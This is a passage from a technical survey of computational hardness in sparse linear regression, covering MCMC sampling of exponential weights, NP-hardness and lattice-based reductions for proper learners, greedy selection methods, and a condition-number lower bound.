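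No step of the argument requires a condition on the design. The error of least squares on one set depends only on the dimension of a subspace. The inequality compares predictions, so it does not require the coefficients to be close to w*. The last term depends only on the prior, which reflects how many sets there are. When two features are highly correlated, such as tc and ldl in the diabetes data, the average can split the weight between sets containing one and sets containing the other, with little effect on the predictions.

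The output is dense because every feature belongs to some set with positive weight. Most coefficients may be tiny, but they are generally nonzero, so the estimator is improper.

It is also nearly optimal statistically, but computing it exactly takes even longer than best subset selection. The numerator for each set requires its own least squares fit, and the sum runs over all sets smaller than the rank of X, not only those of size k. With n = 100 samples and d = 200 features, there are more than 10⁵⁹ such sets. Giving up sparsity in the output therefore does not by itself make a method fast, and an efficient improper learner still needs a way to avoid this enumeration.

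### Sampling instead of summing

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, they form a probability distribution over sets of features. If an algorithm could sample sets from this distribution, it could average the least squares fits for a few thousand of them instead of computing the fit for every set.

The standard tool is a Metropolis–Hastings chain, a random walk over sets. In Rigollet and Tsybakov's version, each step picks one feature at random and proposes to add it if it is absent or remove it if it is present. The chain always accepts a proposed set with a higher weight than the current one. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the proposed set's weight divided by the current set's weight. This ratio doesn't involve Z, so no step requires computing the full sum.

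In simulations with n = 100, d = 200 and k = 10, Rigollet and Tsybakov ran the chain for 10,000 steps and obtained a lower prediction error than six competing methods, including several versions of the Lasso. On a typical data set, the chain found the right features after about 2,000 steps. But these designs were easy, with independent random entries in X. For general designs, they prove only that the average converges as the number of steps goes to infinity, and they don't bound how long this takes.

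Such a bound concerns the mixing time, the number of steps the chain needs, from any starting point, to bring its distribution close to the target. *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (Yang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2015) gives one for Bayesian variable selection, a closely related problem. There, a prior over sets of features combines with the data to give a posterior distribution, which plays the same role as the exponential weights. The paper's chain adds or removes a feature in half of its steps and swaps a selected feature for an unselected one in the other half. If the prior allows at most s features, the mixing time is at most of order n·d·s²·log d, which is polynomial in n, d and s.

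This result needs several conditions:

- No combination of up to s features may come close to cancelling, and a related condition limits how well the best remaining feature can fit pure noise once a small set is in the model.
- The limit s must exceed k by a factor that depends on X, but stay below a constant times n/log d.
- Either every relevant coefficient has a square of at least a constant times σ² log d/n, or the whole signal is so weak that the prior overwhelms it.

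Under the theorem's conditions, nearly all the posterior probability falls on a single set of features, either the true set or the empty one. Yang and colleagues suspect that the chain can be slow for signals of intermediate strength, but they have no proof.

Their simulations fit this suspicion. With independent features and d = 1,000, the chains converged within 20,000 steps at every signal strength tested, far fewer than the theorem allows. With correlated features and n = 500, the chains often failed to converge at intermediate signal strength, but doubling the number of samples fixed this.

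Even when the true set has almost all the posterior probability, the chain can need a number of steps exponential in d, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. The chain changes at most two features at a time, so it can only reach a distant set through the sets in between. If those have very low probability, the chain almost never accepts them. Maleki and colleagues describe a similar barrier, the overlap gap property, which has been proved for some sparse regression problems. Good solutions split into separate clusters with poor fits between them, which rules out certain Markov chains and greedy searches. A different algorithm, or the same one with a different objective, may still succeed.

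Later work speeds up sampling or extends it to less certain posteriors. Zhou, Yang and Vats (2021), in *Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, use the posterior probabilities of neighbouring sets to choose better proposals. Each step takes more computation, but the number of steps no longer grows with d, and they prove that this can reduce the total computation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, shorten the running time of a recent posterior sampler with a method that finds the large coefficients in nearly linear time from about k log d samples. The method works for designs with independent Gaussian entries and similar ones, provided that w* and the noise don't depend on X.

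Montanari and Wu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition*, sample the posterior without a random walk over sets of features. Their prior makes each coefficient zero with a fixed probability and otherwise draws it from a smooth distribution. The posterior can have many separate peaks because the data make the coefficients dependent on each other. They introduce an auxiliary vector of d random numbers that makes the coefficients independent once its value is known. When the logarithm of this vector's density is concave, so that the density has a single peak, standard methods sample the vector efficiently. Given the vector, the algorithm then draws each coefficient separately. In a test with ten features, few enough to compute the posterior exactly, the samples matched it closely.

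Their guarantee covers posteriors that spread over many sets, which Yang and colleagues' theorem does not. The guarantee requires uncorrelated features, a signal about as strong as the noise, and a ratio n/d above some constant, so n must grow in proportion to d, as it must for ordinary least squares. Since a fixed fraction of the coefficients is non-zero, k and the number of samples at the statistical limit also grow in proportion to d. The result is useful for measuring uncertainty about the coefficients, but it does not narrow the gap for small k.

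Montanari and Wu note that exact posterior sampling is NP-hard for an arbitrary design, because a sampler could find the sparsest good fit. Each draw is a sparse set of features, although the average over all sets is dense. When σ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the sets that fit best, so a fast sampler would serve as a proper learner.

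## Why finding the best sparse predictor is hard

No known algorithm finds the best k features on every data set without a nearly exhaustive search. One reason is that the task is NP-hard even without noise, as Natarajan showed in *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear Systems* (1995).

### Covering a set with triples

Natarajan's proof is a reduction from exact cover by three-element sets, which is NP-hard. In that problem, we are given m elements and a list of triples of them, and must decide whether some m/3 of the triples together contain every element exactly once.

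To turn it into regression, make a table with one row per element and one column per triple, and write a 1 wherever the triple contains the element. The outcome y is 1 in every row, and k is m/3. Six elements and five triples give n = 6, d = 5 and k = 2:

| Element | {1,2,3} | {1,4,5} | {2,4,6} | {3,5,6} | {2,3,6} | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
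| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for {1,4,5} and {2,3,6} add up to y, and these two triples are an exact cover. Conversely, any two columns that fit y with squared error below 1 give an exact cover. If both columns are zero in some row, the prediction there is 0 and the squared error is at least 1, so together they must have non-zero entries in all six rows. Each column has only three non-zero entries, so the two can't overlap. The same argument works for m rows and m/3 columns, so a fast algorithm for finding the best fit with m/3 features would solve the covering problem.

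If we delete the column for {2,3,6}, any two of the remaining triples share an element, so no exact cover exists. The best fit with two columns then has a total squared error of 1.5. But a weight of one half on all four columns fits y perfectly, because each element belongs to exactly two of the triples. Least squares quickly finds a perfect fit with or without the deleted column, so its success doesn't show whether a cover exists. The proof applies only to learners that must use at most k features, and it relies on a design matrix built from the covering problem.

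According to *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Natarajan extended an older hardness result from exact solutions to approximate ones, and Davis and colleagues used the same covering problem to prove hardness for the version that fixes the sparsity k and minimises the error.

### What the noise-free proof leaves open

Zhang and colleagues point out that Natarajan's reduction produces a different design matrix X for each covering problem, as if an adversary who knew the algorithm had chosen it. The reduction therefore does not show that the problem is hard for any particular X.

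The errors that the hardness result rules out are also small. A total squared error of 1 averages 1/n per observation, which is below the statistical limit of order k log(d/k)/n for noise of size σ = 1. An algorithm could fail to find the covers and still predict about as well as noisy data allow.

A further limitation involves the restricted eigenvalue constant γ, which measures how close the features come to cancelling. It is the largest number for which

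‖Xv‖/√n ≥ γ‖v‖

holds for every nearly k-sparse vector v, meaning one whose k largest entries make up at least a quarter of the sum of absolute values. (Some papers use the name for γ².) Because tc and ldl are so strongly correlated, γ is at most about 0.32 for the diabetes data after scaling. It is 0 for any design with two identical columns.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) observe in *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* that the Lasso exactly recovers w* from noiseless data whenever γ > 0. So unless P = NP, any NP-hardness proof for the noiseless problem must use designs with γ = 0. Such a proof can't show how the error of efficient algorithms grows as features become more nearly dependent.

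### A fixed design that defeats efficient proper learners

Zhang and colleagues deal with all three limitations. To fix the design in advance, they give every possible triple a column, not just those on the list, and encode the list in y. Each triple also gets three extra columns and three extra rows. With these, a good fit needs one non-zero coefficient to leave a triple out, two to choose a triple on the list, and four to choose one that isn't. If the limit on non-zero coefficients is the number of possible triples plus m/3, the learner has just enough to choose m/3 triples from the list and nothing else. With six elements there are 20 possible triples, so this block of the design has 66 rows and 80 columns, and the limit is 22.

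Because the block depends only on m, an algorithm could use precomputed information about it. The proof therefore assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP but one that most researchers believe. P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve when given an advice string, which is extra information of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the input.

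The same assumption implies that there is a hard distribution over w*, as well as hard individual inputs. Suppose that for every distribution, some short and fast program succeeded with at least a small probability. One could collect the inputs on which such a program fails, find a second program that sometimes succeeds on those, and continue. A polynomial number of programs would then solve every input, and the list of programs would serve as an advice string, which the assumption rules out. So there must be a distribution on which every short and fast program nearly always fails. This argument doesn't construct the distribution, and Gupte and colleagues note that no one knows how to sample from it efficiently. An efficient sampler would give average-case hardness from a worst-case assumption, which no current technique achieves.

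The full design has two halves. The top half contains many copies of the block, arranged so that the learner faces several independent covering problems at once. The top half alone has γ = 0. The bottom half consists of independent Gaussian entries multiplied by a small factor, which raises γ to the required value, anywhere from exponentially small to about 0.03.

Without noise, the bottom half would reveal the answer, so Zhang and colleagues make the coefficients small enough for noise to hide their effect there. The coefficients for one covering problem form a vector of length at most σ/(400γ√n), and the bottom half stretches such a vector by at most 25γ√n. The coefficients therefore shift the outcomes in the bottom half by a total distance of less than σ/16, which is too little to detect reliably against noise of size σ. The learner has to rely on the top half, where a good sparse fit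 requires an exact cover.

This also explains how the error depends on γ. When γ is smaller, noise can mask larger coefficients, and getting them wrong increases the error more. The squared length of the masked coefficients is proportional to σ²/(γ²n).

The theorem applies for any small δ > 0, a suitable k, and any d from 4k up to a fixed polynomial in k. There is then a design with the chosen γ on which every polynomial-time learner with a k-sparse output has, for some k-sparse w*, an expected prediction error of at least

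c · σ²k^(1−δ) log d/(γ²n),

where c is a constant. The Lasso's guarantee has the same factor 1/γ², so no efficient proper learner can improve on that dependence for all designs. Best subset selection has an error of order σ²k log(d/k)/n on the same data. At γ = 0.01, the factor 1/γ² is 10,000, and an efficient proper learner would need about that many times more samples, ignoring constants and the small loss in the power of k.

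The theorem requires the output to have at most k non-zero coefficients. If d = 4k, the smallest value the theorem allows, ordinary least squares has an error of at most 4σ²k/n whatever γ is. Once γ is small enough, this fast improper method beats every efficient proper learner on the hard design. *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015), a follow-up by the same researchers, calls the sparsity condition essential to the proof. It also describes a sequence of problems in which the lower bound for sparse outputs grows without limit while the error of the ordinary Lasso, whose output may be dense, tends to zero.

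The design is a worst case, but it satisfies the usual scaling conditions and doesn't depend on which covering problem the learner faces. Only about 4k of its columns are used for the covering problems. Gupte and colleagues therefore interpret the theorem as a result about k ≈ d/4, and ask whether much sparser predictors are easier to find.

### Whether anything beats exhaustive search

When k is fixed at, say, 10, exhaustive search takes polynomial time, because d¹⁰ is a polynomial in d. NP-hardness then doesn't rule out a faster method, and even a partial improvement would be valuable. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, reducing the time from dᵏ to d^(k/2) would cut 10⁴⁰ steps to 10²⁰.

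Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021), in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression*, give evidence that no such improvement exists. Earlier work by Har-Peled, Indyk and Mahabadi had ruled out only algorithms faster than d^(k/2), under a different conjecture. The new proof assumes the min-weight k-clique conjecture. In a network with d nodes and a weight on each link, a k-clique is a set of k nodes that are all linked to one another. The conjecture is that finding the k-clique with the smallest total link weight takes time dᵏ, up to factors smaller than any fixed power of d. If it holds, for k ≥ 4 no algorithm finds the best k-sparse fit in time d^(k−ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

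The weights are necessary for this conclusion. Fast matrix multiplication finds a clique in an unweighted network in time of about d^(0.79k).

The reduction uses one column per member and one row per pair of members. For a link of weight a, the row has 2√a in the columns of the two members and zeros elsewhere, and the outcome is √a. If the predictor gives each chosen member a coefficient of 1, the squared error in that row is 9a when it chooses both members and a otherwise. The total squared error is therefore a constant plus eight times the total weight of the links among the chosen members. The reduction gives pairs without a link a weight so large that no good fit contains both members.

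Real coefficients need not equal 1, so the construction adds k rows to control them. It splits the members into k groups and gives each group a row with a very large number in all of that group's columns, then sets the row's outcome to the same number. A k-sparse predictor can fit these rows only by using exactly one member of each group, with a coefficient close to 1. A random split puts each member of the best clique in a different group with probability at least about e^(−k), so about eᵏ attempts are enough, and this number doesn't grow with d.

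A second argument for hardness uses lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and the closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. With p basis vectors, the best known algorithm takes about 2ᵖ time. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan use a version in which each basis vector appears once or not at all. They split the basis into k groups and make a column for the sum of every subset of each group. Choosing one column per group then selects a subset of the whole basis. There are d = k · 2^(p/k) columns, so a regression algorithm that took d^((1−ε)k) time would solve the lattice problem in about 2^((1−ε)p) time, faster than any known algorithm.

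For some other measures of error, such as the sum of absolute errors, the strong exponential time hypothesis is enough to prove hardness. This hypothesis is the conjecture that deciding whether a Boolean formula can be true takes, in general, nearly as long as trying every assignment of its variables. A variant rules out faster algorithms even if they can process X for an unlimited time before seeing y. For squared error, Gupte and Vaikuntanathan derive hardness from this hypothesis only for k = 2, where it rules out algorithms that run in time d^(2−ε), and they leave larger k open.

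These results concern almost exact optimisation. In the clique reduction, the term that depends on the clique's weight is a small addition to a large constant, so an algorithm that only comes close to the best fit might miss the clique. The rows that control the coefficients also work only if the predictor has at most k non-zero coefficients, and the design is again a worst case. Easier settings allow small savings, such as Gupte and Lu's algorithm, which takes time d^(k−1) when there is no noise. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) adapts the clique proof to robust regression, which tries to fit the data well after ignoring a few corrupted observations.

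### Turning a lattice into a random design

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan also start from a lattice problem, but nearly all the rows of their designs are random. Let B be the square matrix whose columns are the p basis vectors. The task is to recover a vector z, whose entries are all +1 or −1, given B and the sum of Bz and a small error. This is a binary version of bounded distance decoding, whose presumed hardness underlies new standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. The error's length is at most α times the smallest distance between two possible values of Bz, so z is unique if α is below one half.

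Babai's fast method multiplies the target by the inverse of B and rounds each entry. Multiplying by the inverse can magnify the error, so the method's success depends on the ordinary condition number of the basis, κ(B), which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which B stretches a vector. (This is different from the restricted condition number of X.) The method works whenever α is below 1/(4κ(B)).

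To get a regression problem, Gupte and colleagues replace the choice of signs with a choice of columns. Take p = 4 and k = 2. The four signs form two blocks of two, and each block has four possible patterns. The matrix G has one column for each pattern:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
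| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| z₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The vector z = (+1, −1, −1, −1) is the sum of columns 3 and 5 of G. If w* has a 1 in those two positions and zeros elsewhere, then z = Gw* and Bz = BGw*. In general, G has d = k · 2^(p/k) columns, and w* has one non-zero coefficient per block.

The reduction then multiplies both BG and the target by a matrix R of independent standard Gaussian entries. The product RBG gives the first n − k rows of the design. These rows are independent Gaussian draws with covariance GᵀBᵀBG, so the correlations among the features depend on the basis. The last k rows are fixed and make the coefficients in each block add up to nearly 1, as in the clique reduction. Rounding the entries of a good k-sparse ŵ and multiplying by G recovers z.

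The fixed rows keep the design from being fully random. Gupte and colleagues show that one can drop them and impose the k constraints directly on the coefficients. Alternatively, one can draw all rows from a mixture of k + 1 Gaussian distributions, which takes about log k times as many samples.

A badly conditioned basis produces a design with a small γ, though γ is still at least of order 1/κ(B), ignoring powers of p and k here and below. An efficient proper learner whose prediction error grew like 1/γ^(2s) as γ shrank would therefore solve the decoding problem for α up to about 1/κ(B)^s. Babai's method already achieves this for s = 1, so s below 1 would be an advance, and s = 0 corresponds to the statistical limit. Gupte and colleagues sum this up as "if you beat Lasso, you beat Babai", but their guarantee for a Lasso solution cut down to its k largest coefficients has s = 2, and a proper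 learner would need s below 1, not just below 2, to improve on Babai.

The reduction takes polynomial time when k is d raised to a fixed power below 1. For smaller k, the number of columns grows faster than any polynomial in p, so the conclusion is weaker. The best known algorithm for binary decoding takes time 2^(O(p/log log p)) when α is one over a polynomial in p. A polynomial-time proper learner near the statistical limit would still give a faster one whenever k grew faster than log log p.

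Gupte and colleagues also use known results in cryptography to obtain a distribution over regression problems that is hard on average if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. This distribution is easy to sample, unlike the one in Zhang and colleagues' proof. The sparse solution is unique, but the designs have γ = 0. Whether a natural distribution with positive γ is equally hard remains open.

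A second theorem covers features that are uncorrelated, apart from the same k fixed rows. With fewer than about k log d samples, many sparse vectors can fit the data, and finding even one of them is hard under a related lattice assumption. That is too few samples to identify w*, so the theorem concerns fitting rather than prediction.

### Which outputs the lattice theorems rule out

In their abstract, Gupte and colleagues describe the main result as evidence of hardness for all efficient algorithms. But the result only covers algorithms that output a k-sparse vector, which both their definition of the problem and their theorem about improving on the Lasso require. Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and Gupte state the same requirement in their slides for *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*. The proof depends on it. Each of the k blocks needs at least one non-zero coefficient, so a k-sparse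 vector has exactly one per block, which identifies a single pattern of signs. A dense vector can spread its weight over several patterns and produce fractions instead of signs.

These designs are easy for an improper learner. The columns of RBG span at most p dimensions, and the fixed rows add at most k more, so with independent Gaussian noise, ordinary least squares has an error of at most σ²(p + k)/n. Since d/k = 2^(p/k), p equals k log₂(d/k), and this error matches the statistical limit up to a constant factor. Ordinary least squares also does well under the arbitrary noise that the main theorem allows. Its error is then at most the mean square of the noise, while the guarantee for best subset selection is four times that.

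Buhai and colleagues therefore correctly describe the result as hardness for proper learning under random designs. The proof requires the output to be k-sparse and the features to be strongly correlated in a way determined by the lattice basis. A similar proof for improper learners would need designs whose columns span far more than k log(d/k) dimensions, since otherwise ordinary least squares predicts well.

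## Allowing extra variables: greedy algorithms and their limits

Most of the hardness proofs so far concern learners that may use at most k features. In practice, a few extra features may be acceptable. The relaxed task is to find a predictor ŵ with at most s features, where s is larger than k, that fits the data almost as well as the best k features do:

‖y − Xŵ‖² ≤ ‖y − Xw‖² + ε for every k-sparse w.

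Extra features weaken the guarantee on prediction error. The noise argument for best subset selection still works with s + k features in place of 2k, so the guaranteed error grows roughly in proportion to s. A predictor with ten times as many features as w* needs about ten times as many samples for the same guarantee.

The required size of s depends on the restricted condition number κ. Work on this task defines κ as the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of ‖Xv‖² over unit vectors v with at most s + k non-zero entries. In the diabetes data, tc and ldl alone make κ at least 1.9/0.1 = 19 after scaling.

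### Adding one feature at a time

Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with no features and repeats three steps until it has s of them:

1. Compute the residuals, the part of y that the current predictor doesn't explain.
2. Add the feature whose column has the largest inner product with the residuals, ignoring its sign.
3. Refit least squares on all the features chosen so far.

Forward stepwise regression differs only in the second step, where it adds the feature that lowers the error most after refitting.

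Suppose the current error exceeds that of the best k features by some amount. Adding all k of those features would remove the excess, so at least one of them has to be useful by itself. If the features were uncorrelated and equally scaled, the best one would remove at least a fraction 1/k of the excess. In general the guaranteed fraction is 1/(kκ), because features that nearly cancel can be useful together and almost useless separately. The excess therefore shrinks geometrically, and

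s = kκ · log(initial excess/ε)

features are enough, up to a constant. Axiotis and Sviridenko (2020), in *Sparse Convex Optimization via Adaptively Regularized Hard Thresholding*, trace this bound to Natarajan's 1995 paper, the same one that proved the problem NP-hard. Its weakness is the logarithm. With k = 10 and κ = 19, each tenfold reduction in ε adds more than 400 features to the guarantee.

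### Exchanging features

Matching pursuit never removes a feature, so early mistakes stay in the model. A variant with replacement starts from any s features. In each round it adds the feature with the largest inner product, drops the one with the smallest coefficient, and refits.

Iterative hard thresholding can exchange many features at once. It starts from ŵ = 0. Each iteration takes a gradient step, adding a small multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xŵ) to ŵ, then keeps the s coefficients largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If s = 2 and the gradient step gives (3.1, −0.2, 1.4, 0.9), the result is (3.1, 0, 1.4, 0).

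For methods of this kind, s of order kκ² is enough however small ε is. When some k features fit the data perfectly, the replacement method needs only s > kκ²/4, so it needs no extra features if κ < 2.

The second factor of κ comes from the rule for dropping features. A coefficient's size gives an upper limit on how much the fit suffers without it, but the true loss can be smaller by a factor of κ. An example that Axiotis and Sviridenko constructed shows the effect. With k = 1 and κ = 4, it has 21 features, each affecting one row of its own:

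| Group | Number of features | Entry in X | Outcome | Coefficient if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total squared error is 48 with no features and 32 with the group 1 feature alone. Suppose the replacement method starts with eight features from group 3, which leave an error of 40. Groups 1 and 2 tie for the largest inner product, and tiny changes to the outcomes break the tie in favour of group 2 and make its coefficient slightly less than 1. The method adds a group 2 feature, drops one from group 3, and reaches an error of 37. In the next round it adds another group 2 feature and drops the previous one, whose coefficient is now the smallest. It repeats this exchange forever and never adds the group 1 feature, which alone gives a lower error than the eight features it keeps.

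The features in this example are uncorrelated and differ only in scale, so rescaling the columns would fix the problem. The problem is harder to fix when features are correlated.

To fix this, Axiotis and Sviridenko add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. This makes the penalised problem well conditioned, so the size of a coefficient reliably indicates how useful its feature is. In the example, the coefficients of the three groups become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The algorithm now keeps group 2 features, and after three exchanges the selected features, refitted without the penalty, have an error of 31, which is below the target.

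The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the features in the target model, which can leave the algorithm stuck at a poor fit. Ideally these features would be exempt, but they are unknown. Axiotis and Sviridenko prove that whenever progress stalls, the target features account for at least a fraction 1/(2κ + 3) of the sum of squared penalised coefficients. The algorithm therefore picks a penalised feature at random, with probability proportional to its squared coefficient, and permanently lifts its penalty. After about 2kκ draws on average, it has exempted all the target features. Each run succeeds with probability at least 0.2, so a few repetitions suffice, and a binary search finds the target model's unknown error.

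This adaptively regularised method needs

s = k(12κ + 6)

features, with no dependence on ε. A deterministic successor by the same two researchers, *Iterative Hard Thresholding with Adaptive Regularization* (2022), keeps the order kκ and runs faster.

The constants are large. With k = 4 and κ = 19, the formula gives 936 features, while the diabetes data have only ten. Experiments are more encouraging. Axiotis and Sviridenko compared the training error of five methods at equal sparsity on eight public data sets with 8 to 401 features. They chose these sets because the methods differed on them; on some others, all the methods did about equally well. The most accurate method was a slow local search that tries every possible new feature before each exchange. The adaptively regularised method usually beat matching pursuit with and without replacement, though its results were uneven.

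### Features that distract a greedy search

An example from Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, shows why none of these methods can do better than order kκ. Take n = 100 rows in which every outcome is 1. Fifty features each cover one pair of rows, and two more features, A and B, alternate between 1.1 and −0.9 in opposite order. The first four rows are:

| Row | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Other pairs | A | B | y |
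|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

A and B add up to 0.2 in every row, so giving each a coefficient of 5 fits y perfectly with two features. But a greedy method evaluates features one at a time. If each column is scaled to length 1, the inner product with y is about 1.00 for A and for B, and 1.41 for every pair feature. The method therefore adds a pair feature, which fits two rows exactly and leaves the others unchanged. A and B then have even smaller inner products with the remaining error, so the method keeps adding pair features until it has used all fifty.

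A and B have a correlation of −0.98, so κ is at least 100 and the example doesn't contradict the guarantee of order kκ. Axiotis and Sviridenko observe that iterative hard thresholding, the local search and their own method also fail on this example if they start without A and B. Foster, Karloff and Thaler state that the Lasso fails on it too, but they don't include the proof.

The fifty features predict perfectly. The search's only failure is that it uses 25 times as many features as necessary, which wouldn't matter in improper learning.

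### How many extra features are still too few

A different algorithm might avoid the distractors. In the worst case, however, Foster, Karloff and Thaler prove that no efficient algorithm can manage with even a very generous allowance of extra features. For any small δ > 0, they rule out

s = k · 2^((log d)^(1−δ)).

This factor grows faster than any power of log d but more slowly than any fixed power of d. With a million features and δ = 0.1, it is about 28,000, ignoring constants. The result holds even if some set of k features fits the data perfectly and the algorithm is allowed a total squared error as large as n^0.99. Always predicting zero gives an error of n on these data, so the algorithm only has to do slightly better than that.

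The assumption is that some problems in NP have no randomised algorithm running in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time N^((log N)^c) for some constant c on inputs of size N. This is stronger than P ≠ NP but widely believed. Under a further conjecture about probabilistically checkable proofs, the ruled-out factor becomes a fixed power of d.

A simpler version of the proof, for a factor of about log d, extends Natarajan's argument, which is based on exact covers. Feige had shown how to turn a Boolean formula into a list of sets. If some assignment makes the formula true, k of the sets cover every element exactly once. If no assignment does, even c · k log d sets, for a constant c just below 1, leave some element uncovered. As in Natarajan's table, each uncovered element adds at least 1 to the squared error. Stacking many copies of the table multiplies this error, so even a very inaccurate fit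 is enough to determine whether a small cover exists.

To get the larger factor, Foster, Karloff and Thaler use randomly chosen sets and their complements. A set and its complement together cover every row, but with high probability, no small collection of sets without such a pair has a linear combination close to 1 in every row. A sparse fit must therefore contain such pairs, and the reduction arranges the pairs to encode an assignment for the formula.

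These hardness results don't apply to learners that can output dense models. The outcome is 1 in every row of every hard instance, so an improper learner can predict 1. Foster, Karloff and Thaler also prove a version with Gaussian noise, but ordinary least squares still has its usual guarantee in that setting.

### The condition-number barrier

Because that theorem doesn't involve κ, it leaves open whether some efficient algorithm needs fewer than order kκ features. Axiotis and Sviridenko conjectured that none does. In August 2026, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, proved this under the small-set expansion hypothesis. For any fixed c above 0 and any constant C, no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee a fit within ε of the best k features while using at most

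s = C · kκ^(1−c)

features. A fully automated system at Google, based on the company's Gemini model, first found the proof, and the three researchers then checked and edited it.

The hypothesis concerns networks of d nodes in which the weights of the links at each node add up to 1. The expansion of a set of nodes is the share of its link weight that leads out of the set. It is near 0 for a closed group and near 1 for a small set of nodes with hardly any links among themselves. Let η be a small number and k a suitable fixed fraction of d. The hypothesis, which is unproven, is that no efficient algorithm can tell two cases apart:

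- **Yes:** some set of exactly k nodes has expansion at most η.
- **No:** every set of exactly k nodes has expansion at least 1 − η.

Lin and colleagues turn the network into a regression problem with one feature per node. A link of weight a becomes a row with √a in the column of one node, −√a in the column of the other, and an outcome of 0. Each node also gets a row with √μ in its own column and an outcome of 1/√μ, where μ is a small constant. Four nodes with links 1–2 and 3–4 of weight 1 and μ = 0.25 give this table:

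| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| link 1–2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| link 3–4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| node 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| node 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| node 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| node 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

With no features, the total squared error is 16. A coefficient of 4 fits a node's own row, but the link rows penalise any difference between linked nodes. Nodes 1 and 2 are linked only to each other, so both can have a coefficient of 4, which lowers the error to 8. Nodes 1 and 3 are each linked to a node whose coefficient is 0, so their best coefficients are 0.8, which lowers the error only to 14.4. Finding a good sparse fit therefore requires finding a group of nodes with few links to the rest.

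In general, the error without any features is d/μ. In the yes case, giving every node in the closed group a coefficient of 1/(η + μ) lowers it by at least k/(η + μ), which is close to k/μ when η is small. In the no case, nearly every selected node has links leading out of the selection, and s features lower the error by at most about

s/(½ + μ),

which is less than 2 per feature.

The condition number of this design is at most 1 + 2/μ, so for small μ the gain in the yes case is about kκ/2. In the no case, an algorithm would need at least about kκ/4 features to match that gain. An algorithm that uses only C · kκ^(1−c) features can't do this once μ is small enough, so we can tell from its error which case holds.

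For instance, let C = 1, c = ½ and μ = 0.05. Then κ is at most 41, and the algorithm may use √41·k ≈ 6.4k features. For very small η, the error falls by nearly 20k in the yes case and by at most about 11.6k in the no case. This gap is proportional to k, so the problem remains hard even for an algorithm that only needs to come within a fixed distance of the best fit.

The hardest step is handling returned sets of the wrong size, because the no case guarantees high expansion only for sets of exactly k nodes. Lin and colleagues divide the returned set into a core with low expansion and a remainder that expands well. The core cannot have more than k nodes, because a random k of them would then expand too little for the no case. If it has fewer, adding arbitrary nodes to reach k gives a set that must expand well, which is possible only if the core's size is a tiny fraction of k. The core therefore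 contributes little to the fit. For the remainder, a version of Cheeger's inequality, which relates expansion to quadratic forms, limits the gain per feature.

For each choice of c and C, μ is fixed, so κ stays below a constant on all the hard instances, however large d becomes. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on nearly degenerate designs. Because μ is fixed, each family of instances also rules out only a constant multiple of k, such as 6.4k in the example. Ruling out larger multiples requires a smaller μ and a larger κ.

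The outcomes are far from what a sparse linear model with random noise would produce. Every unused feature leaves an error of 1/μ in its own row, and k is a small fraction of d, so even the best k features leave most of the error. The theorem shows that matching the best sparse predictor is hard when no sparse predictor fits well, but not that prediction is hard when y is Xw* plus random noise.

Dense predictors again escape. A coefficient of 1/μ on every feature fits every row exactly, and ordinary least squares finds it immediately.

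### When each prediction may read only a few features

None of the hardness results so far apply to dense outputs, because an improper learner could read all the features. In online sparse regression, the learner can read only a few features of each example. For instance, patients might arrive one at a time. The learner chooses a few tests for each patient, sees only those results, makes a prediction and then learns the true outcome. Its regret after T rounds is its total squared error minus that of the best k-sparse linear predictor of bounded length. The learner is improper because it may compute its predictions in any way and choose different tests for each patient.

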